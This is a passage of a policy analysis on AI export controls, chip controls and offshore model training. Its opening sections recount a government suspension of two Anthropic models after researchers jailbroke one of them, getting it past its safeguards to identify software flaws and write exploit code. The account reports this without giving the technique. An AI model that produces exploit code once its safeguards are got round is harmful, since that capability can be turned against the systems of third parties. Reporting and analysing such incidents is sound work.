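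### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic gave the government a chance to test Fable 5 and received its approval before releasing the model, according to a person close to the company cited by the Miami Herald.

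Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

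The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening and left its older models online.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access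 to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later published more specific evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could check it on public models, and the government has not published its own evidence.

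The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day.

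In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, and staff and computing power to help test them. By September, Lutnick was telling Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

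The order of events best supports the case that approval can hold without chip controls. By the administration's account, it first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model voluntarily, without success. A letter with penalties attached worked within hours. Less than three weeks later, the government also had a commitment covering future releases, although no statute required one. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong reasons to settle quickly, and a company with less at stake might have held out longer.

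The government wanted other developers to notice. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary testing route that Trump's June order set up. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was answering a congressman who doubted whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. The testing scheme is voluntary on paper, but it is now backed by the threat of export controls.

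### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. He cited two provisions as his authority. One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is in the export regulations and covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

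The main legal problem is that using a hosted model may not count as an export. A user abroad types a request and receives an answer, while the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the agency's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the agency lacked that power.

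For foreigners inside the United States, the rules treat only a release of controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that letting someone use Fable 5 probably does not release the technology behind it. The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a practice known as distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a deemed export.

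Rozenshtein's analysis is somewhat more favorable to the government. On his reading, export law fits the parameters well and could arguably cover particular answers, such as working attack code, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from getting out, which the two sides disputed. The military-intelligence provision is also an odd fit, because it concerns a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners.

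Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. The government lifted the order a week later, before any court had settled whether it was lawful. A future administration that wanted to use the same power against a developer willing to challenge it in court could not be sure of winning.

Members of Congress objected to the process as much as to the legal theory. On 18 June four representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other companies' models against it, and how Anthropic could get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had taken the interagency and public notice steps that the emerging-technology provision requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). Kessler later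 told the House committee that there had been no interagency review, and that "is informed" letters do not need one.

Suspicion about motives made this worse. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June order. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but says the order would have needed a proper procedure even if the technical evidence had been sound. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and remedies short of a total shutdown. Anthropic had itself asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but objected that this order met none of its conditions, which included clear rules and a basis in technical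 facts.

### Where users went in the meantime

If customers simply switch to a foreign model when their own government withdraws one, the withdrawal protects nobody and costs a domestic company money. The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), added up its traffic by company for each week of June:

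| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models, China) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The post concludes that the ban cost Anthropic three percentage points of share and that GLM took most of them. Its own numbers only weakly support this. It measures the three-point loss from the week Fable 5 came out, when curiosity would have pushed Anthropic's share up. Compared with the week before that, the loss is 1.5 points. Total traffic was growing quickly, so Anthropic handled about a fifth more traffic in the last full week of the suspension than it had before Fable 5 came out. DeepSeek's share fell by nearly seven points over the same month without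 a ban.

The daily figures fit the post's explanation even less well. Over the three days after the shutdown, use of the existing GLM model was below its usual level. It jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a cheap and capable open-weight model that would have attracted users with or without the shutdown. Price was already pushing customers toward models like this. DigitalToday describes American AI companies moving from flat subscriptions to usage-based charges, and large customers such as Walmart and Uber responding with spending caps or cheaper models.

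There is little sign of a mass move to foreign models, though 18 days is a short time and Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older Opus 4.8. The small change is stronger evidence because OpenRouter's users can switch unusually easily, but they are a small part of the market and may not resemble the companies that buy from Anthropic directly.

Foreign governments may react more strongly than programmers did. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days. Some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If governments act on that reasoning, each use of the power will help build up developers and data centres beyond its reach.

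### What the order could not reach

The June order shows that a government can block access to a domestic company's hosted model worldwide, almost immediately, without controlling chips. It worked because Anthropic kept the model's parameters on servers it controlled and had staff, property and executives within reach of American courts.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, turning off Anthropic's servers would have changed little. Foreign developers also didn't need the US government's permission to release models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the suspension, and if Anthropic's tests are right, users of Kimi K2.7 could have reproduced the exploit that alarmed the government.

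The order restricted who could access two finished models, but it did not restrict training. Nothing in Lutnick's published wording prevented Anthropic's American employees from using the models in-house or training their successors. Chatham House similarly criticizes pre-release restrictions in general for not slowing development at the frontier.

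## The case against relying on compute controls

Some critics say compute controls will not hold back a determined developer, and others say the controls do damage whether or not they work. Nearly all of them are discussing American restrictions on China, which Washington designed to stay ahead of a rival. Only some of their criticism applies to chip controls meant to make developers submit to testing.

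### Doing more with fewer chips

Chip controls rest on the idea that whoever has the best hardware will build the best models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this no longer holds, because developers now also improve their models through better algorithms and designs and cheaper ways of running them. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors by managing memory better and training on synthetic data.

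Open-weight models also weaken compute controls. A developer that cannot afford a frontier training run can download a model someone else trained and build on it. According to Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs*, Beijing sees open release as a lifeline because Chinese companies short of compute can learn from experiments all over the world.

Rhodium, a research firm, still thinks efficiency complements compute rather than replaces it. Developers with plenty of chips also adopt the new techniques and use the compute they save to build bigger models. DeepSeek itself has called its limited access to chips a serious obstacle. When its app became a worldwide hit in January 2025, the company lacked the compute to serve all its new users.

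This is a good reply if the question is who is ahead, but it is less reassuring to a regulator worried about what a model can do, since an efficient developer could be well behind the frontier and still train a dangerous model.

### Whether denial builds a rival industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls gave Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he puts the share at zero.

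The mechanism is plausible because a chipmaker needs customers to fund its research and give it practice in production, and a ban on Nvidia's chips sends those customers to Huawei. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, Huawei has used this protection to expand its research and output, and its executives openly acknowledge the role of American policy. But Huang has sales to gain from the argument, and the controls may not be the only cause of Huawei's expansion. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who think demand in China for affordable AI services could speed the move to domestic chips. The same analysts concede that tighter controls could partly restrict China's access to advanced computing.

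Beijing wanted its own chip industry even without US controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not its best. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by then Beijing was steering buyers to domestic chips. Critics of the controls can answer that the earlier ban caused this policy. The order of events fits both explanations, but it does show that offering the chips again was not enough to reverse the policy.

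Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei customers, but banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Someone could therefore accept Huang's argument about chips and still want to keep the machines out of China.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, helps to test the argument with projections under two policies. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Under the first policy, Washington strictly enforces its controls. Under the second, it makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies.

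| US compute in 2030, as a multiple of China's | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is entirely right, selling chips to China keeps its own chip output low, and denying them makes that output grow quickly. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would produce a bigger lead before then, twelvefold in 2027 compared with sevenfold if sales continued. After 2030 controls would look worse, because China would have a supply of chips that no foreign government could cut off. Huang's argument is therefore stronger over decades than over the next few years, which are the years most supporters of controls care about.

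### Gaps between national rules

Each country writes its own export rules, and the differences between them create loopholes. *Silent Saboteurs* gives an example from chipmaking. After October 2022, American toolmakers had to pull their engineers out of China's advanced chip plants, but their foreign competitors had to withdraw only staff with American passports. In early 2025, the Dutch and Japanese governments were still refusing to go further. Their companies argued that Chinese engineers already knew the machines and would take over the work, and that outsiders would then lose sight of what the plants were doing.

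Closing one gap in compute controls tends to reveal another. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and favours open digital markets, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls can work only by covering more and more of the digital economy. Triolo, a partner in a consultancy who leads its China work, makes a similar complaint in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that a short list of critical technologies has grown to cover much of the chip sector.

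Mueller compares the controls to America's attempt to restrict cryptography exports in the 1990s, which the government abandoned after businesses and civil-liberties groups resisted. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone can copy encryption software but not an advanced chip. Supporters of controls see the same gaps and want the government to close them. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

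Chatham House expects developers to get around any single point of control, so it proposes three layers, all of which a developer would have to defeat. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models. They would restrict who can use a finished model, how much they can use it, and what they can ask it to do. They would also check who gets access to frontier systems through the cloud.

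If each layer stopped 70% of attempts, to use an invented figure, and the layers failed independently, about 3% of attempts would get through all three. But the layers would often fail together. A data centre in a permissive jurisdiction could ignore both the training threshold and the identity checks, and a developer running an open-weight model on its own chips would avoid the limits on use as well. Chatham House accepts that the layers need shared rules among allies, because otherwise each becomes another national regime with gaps around it. Two of the three layers also work through compute, so the proposal reduces reliance on export controls more than it reduces reliance on compute.

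### Lost sales and influence

Commercial objections to chip controls grew in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have let 18 favoured countries buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most others and kept China shut out. Nvidia, which had lobbied against the rule alongside Microsoft and Oracle, called it a "regulatory morass" that would squander America's technological advantage. The company had a large financial stake, since it earned more abroad than in the United States and took 17% of its revenue from China, according to Fortune (2025).

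Huang's case is about influence as well as revenue. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology, so long as Americans get the best chips first and can buy the most. He argues that customers who build on Nvidia's products will come to depend on the United States. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

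David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made a narrower argument while at the White House in 2025. He accepted that China should not get the leading chips but opposed restricting sales to everyone else, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. He told an audience that with such restrictions, Americans might one day find that "Huawei is everywhere", Tom's Hardware reported. By July he was also defending sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China as a way to deprive Huawei of customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

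Amodei replies that selling China even older chips is self-defeating because the chips help Chinese developers improve their models. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) contrasts this with the view of another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, that each sale takes revenue from Huawei and slows it down. Both could be right, because a sale can hurt China's chipmakers while helping its AI developers, and an approval regime is mainly concerned with the developers.

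There is independent evidence that controls are expensive. Crosignani and Silva, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers that had to stop selling certain technologies to selected Chinese firms. The suppliers struggled to find new customers and lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that lost revenue also reduces research spending. Its model assumes a complete break with the Chinese market, so it describes a worst case.

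*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) explains how these costs weaken the controls. During the Cold War, technology companies put up with export bans because the government was their biggest backer. The government paid for 65% of American research and development in 1960, but only 19% in 2024. Companies now depend far more on foreign customers, so they lobby hard, and policy swings between strict and lax. China stockpiles equipment in the lax periods, and American firms never get the stability they need to plan.

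Bloomfield and Gordon take the commercial damage seriously but still want stricter controls, combined with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. One objection is that chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, so losing sales to China costs them little. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run but argue that companies plan new factories and research around the size of their future market. They also admit that the credits would go to some of the world's richest companies.

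### Resentment in the lower tiers

The Diffusion Rule's limits covered 17 of the European Union's 27 member states, including Poland, Austria and Greece, according to the European Parliament (2025), whose members complained that the rule split the single market. Two members of the European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, warned that second-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models instead of building their own. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule also aggravated Israel, and critics expected it to push undecided countries towards China.

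The rule's defenders said that its limits matched where the chips already were and would have had little immediate effect. That claim was never tested, because the Trump administration revoked the rule days before it was due to apply. The resentment over the rule is still relevant, because many proposals for enforcing safety rules through chips would also divide countries into groups.

A chip-access tier that a government can enter by changing its laws should cause less anger than one based on how much Washington trusts it. Poland, for example, is bound by the EU AI Act, which is stricter than any federal AI law in the United States. If access to chips had depended on having rules for dangerous models, Poland would have had a better claim to the top tier than the United States, which wrote the list.

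The worry about dependence would remain. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and to spread their infrastructure across like-minded states. Each country that does this has less to lose from an American refusal.

### Who gains from the controls

An office that decides who may buy chips has power over every developer that needs them, and the companies already at the frontier may benefit. *Silent Saboteurs* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lobbied for wider controls, have an apparent business interest in holding back challengers abroad. Both companies spend billions on closed models, and competition from cheap open-weight models lowers the price they can charge. Mueller goes further and treats the controls largely as protection for a few big American firms.

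*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei's plans for testing and pacing. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that the proposals all help Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require.

These motives are real, but they do not show whether the policy is good, and Nvidia has at least as much money at stake on the other side. Karpf concludes that the government should regulate AI companies more forcefully and stop letting them design the rules. This is an objection to who writes an approval regime, and the regime's supporters could accept it.

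State power is harder to deal with. A supply chain with only a few firms is easy for a government to control, so that control is also easy to abuse. Lutnick's June order showed that one official can quickly restrict a company and freely revise the terms. If he also decided who received chips, a developer that displeased the government could lose both its current products and its ability to train new ones. Belfield's joint project, in which manufacturers might sell their best chips to a single buyer, would concentrate this power most. Published criteria, a right of appeal and control shared among several governments would reduce the risk of abuse, but they would also slow decisions.

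### Chips as bargaining counters

A government that restricts chips for safety may later trade them for something else. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China the leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By July the administration was letting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China resume. Security experts and former Trump officials protested to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while others assumed the White House wanted concessions in the coming trade talks. The administration also demanded a share of chipmakers' sales to China, which gave the government a financial interest in the exports it was supposed to control.

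The White House and Congress also disagree about the purpose of the controls. According to CEPA, a think tank, the White House believes it can only shape China's rise, while Congress still thinks denial can work. *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts that the confusion will continue, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

Approval is hard to enforce through chips if chip controls can be bargained away, because a developer abroad has little reason to accept inspections if it expects the next trade deal to restore its supply. Congress could write the safety conditions into law so that negotiators could not waive them. Bargaining can sometimes help, though. According to Steptoe, the Biden administration let G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, have chips in 2024 on condition that it improved its security and reduced its partnerships with Chinese technology firms.

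### Holding back a rival and enforcing a safety rule

Chip controls can aim to make a rival fall behind or to stop anyone from training a powerful model without review. Under the second kind, a licensed Chinese developer could buy as many chips as it liked, countries could earn access by adopting standards, and Nvidia would lose fewer sales than under the first.

Other objections are more serious when compute controls enforce a safety rule than when they protect a country's lead. A country trying to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling, because a rival with a few extra chips is still behind. But a safety rule can fail if one unlicensed developer gets enough chips for one dangerous model. A domestic chip industry would also let a government ignore the rule permanently. Huang's argument about dependence therefore has a use he may not have intended, because only a country that relies on foreign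 chips can be threatened with losing them. The argument favours selling chips on conditions over refusing to sell them, provided the seller's government really would stop deliveries.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that chip controls failed to open a lasting gap with China and that denying rivals American models will do no better. They still want the United States to regulate AI at home, which shows that someone can support domestic regulation without supporting export controls. They note that Chinese developers had put more than 700 models through government review by the end of 2025, and conclude that Washington need not wait for China to act first. Because China's review deals mainly with content, this is better evidence that a fast-moving industry can operate under an approval requirement than that China would hold back a dangerous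 model.

*Recursive Self-Denial* attributes to Anthropic and many China hawks an argument that combines the two aims. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, they say, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. In this argument, chip controls give American developers time to go through review without losing their lead, but they do not bring any Chinese developer under review. Beijing, having experienced chip controls as a way to keep it behind, would also have good reason to distrust them later as a way to enforce a shared safety rule.

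## Do developers move training to escape rules?

A developer that dislikes a rule can move a training run, hold a product back from one market, or move the company itself. These moves differ greatly in cost and let the developer avoid different rules, although the illustrative model treated leaving as a single decision. Chinese developers have moved training abroad on a large scale. American developers have released products late in Europe, and some have talked about leaving Europe or California but stayed.

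### Chinese training runs in Southeast Asia

The clearest evidence that developers can move training comes from Chinese companies, though they were escaping an American chip control rather than an approval rule. US export rules stopped them from buying Nvidia's best chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began requiring licences for data centres that serve them. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Offshore training had grown steadily since the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and that timing is good evidence that the companies moved training to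 escape the chip control.

Press reports give chip counts for three deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. The largest deal is ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth when the plan became public, according to The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*. ByteDance was also in talks about chips in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

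We can roughly estimate what these clusters could train by assuming that each chip delivers 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second, again about 40% of its peak, and that the renter uses the whole cluster for one run.

| Renter and place | Chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 8 weeks | 18 months |
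| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 9 days | 12 weeks |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 4 days | 5 weeks |

Tan doubts that renting on INF Tech's scale matters much, because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Even so, about two months of training on INF Tech's cluster could produce a model that the AI Act would cover.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two-thirds of the rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which would put roughly 15% of China's compute there. Companies also use this capacity to serve overseas customers, so the share used for training is smaller.

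Nobody publishes a list of tenants, and estimates of the Chinese presence vary widely. Garcia Herrero links 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, based on known owners and tenants. The figure rises to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

Moving was fairly easy because the companies didn't have to build data centres. They usually leased space in ones that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. Tan says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new compute on contracts of five to seven years, which suggests that they did not see the arrangement as temporary. They could also have rented legally in the United States, but Tan thinks they probably preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders. If so, they chose sites partly to avoid being watched, which is a more relevant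 concern for an approval regime than a search for chips alone.

Training abroad also has drawbacks. Companies that rent computing capacity share it with other customers and may have to wait for the operator to schedule their work, as Tom's Hardware notes. Chinese companies are also not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to train at home when they customise a model on a client's records. Many train abroad and run the finished models in China, since weaker chips are good enough for running them. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the rising risks of using Southeast Asian compute, describes this as a common compromise.

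Some Chinese developers kept their training in China. DeepSeek had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect and trained there, according to The Irish Times' sources. Meituan, a consumer-internet company, said it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, Fortune (2026) reports.

The case of Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, is disputed. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". A Chinese official told the Americans to stop smearing the country's AI industry, according to The Standard's *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. Whether Moonshot broke the law depended on how it got the chips, because buying them was illegal but renting them apparently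 was not, as Tom's Hardware explains.

These cases strongly support one premise of the argument for chip controls: that developers can move training to another country. When the United States limited the chips available in China, large developers found others abroad within months and kept training. But ByteDance and Alibaba moved only the computing, and remained Chinese companies with Chinese customers. Renting chips in Malaysia would get them out of a rule about data centres in China, but Beijing could still regulate the companies and the services they offered at home.

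Approval rules have had little chance to cause a similar move, because the United States, the EU and China all let developers train models without a licence. China's approval rule covers public services, so a company that trains its model in Malaysia still has to register the service before offering it to the Chinese public.

### When the law depends on where training happened

Where a model is trained can decide whether a law applies, even if the developer chose the site for other reasons. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, for training its image generator Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs. The claim depended on Stability having copied the photographs onto servers or computers in the UK (DLA Piper, 2025). Getty withdrew it during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place there (Tobitt, 2025). A claim about Getty's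 database rights depended on the same facts and ended with it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

Getty then challenged the finished model, which had been trained abroad. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025, as Adde (2026) describes in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as software, but found that the model was not one because it did not store the photographs.

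The ruling may be overturned. A judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the legal question could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court took a different view of models in a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and it treated the memorised text as a copy. On that reasoning, training abroad protects a developer less, because the model still contains the copy wherever it is used.

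The British case shows that a company can escape a rule by training abroad, whether or not it intends to, and that an outsider may struggle to prove where training happened even after taking the developer to court. A government that required licences only for training on its own soil would face both problems. The case does not show that Stability trained abroad to avoid copyright law.

The EU AI Act tries to prevent developers from escaping European copyright rules by moving training abroad. Its preamble applies those rules to training outside the EU, and Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of data mining.

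This reaches further than British law but gives copyright owners less protection. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not bind anyone by itself, and requiring a copyright policy does not make every copy on a foreign server illegal. The Act also gives a photographer no new claim for damages and leaves enforcement to the European Commission.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often released AI products in Europe later than elsewhere. The table gives five prominent examples.

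| Product | First release | EU release | Reason the company or regulator gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts |
| Llama 3.2 vision models (Meta) | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
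| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, might force Apple to open its systems to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific rule |

The delays in the table range from under three months to about 18 months, and the stated reasons mostly concern privacy and competition. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all these launches, so they could not have directly delayed the products. Uncertainty about the coming law may have made companies more cautious.

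The companies' explanations also deserve some scepticism. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act when it announced its delay, and withholding a popular product puts pressure on regulators. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the company's explanation as an admission that Apple was limiting competition.

Four of the five products did reach Europe. This fits the earlier calculation that a developer would rather go through European approval than lose a fifth of its market. Llama was the exception, probably in part because Meta gave its models away and lost no direct sales by excluding Europeans. Meta's licence still let people in the EU use products that other companies had built on the models.

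Developers had already trained the underlying models when they delayed these releases, and they kept offering the products in other countries. The delays are therefore evidence that a market's rules can change what companies sell there, but not that the rules drive training abroad.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Leaving would have ended service to European customers but would not have moved any training, because OpenAI was not training its main models in Europe.

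OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September, and in July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and Google signed too. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law, but it kept operating in Europe, where the Act applies to it anyway.

California had a similar dispute over SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that moving would not exempt companies, since the bill applied to any company doing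 business in California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody knows which developers would have left California because of it. When he signed SB 53 a year later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in the state. Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

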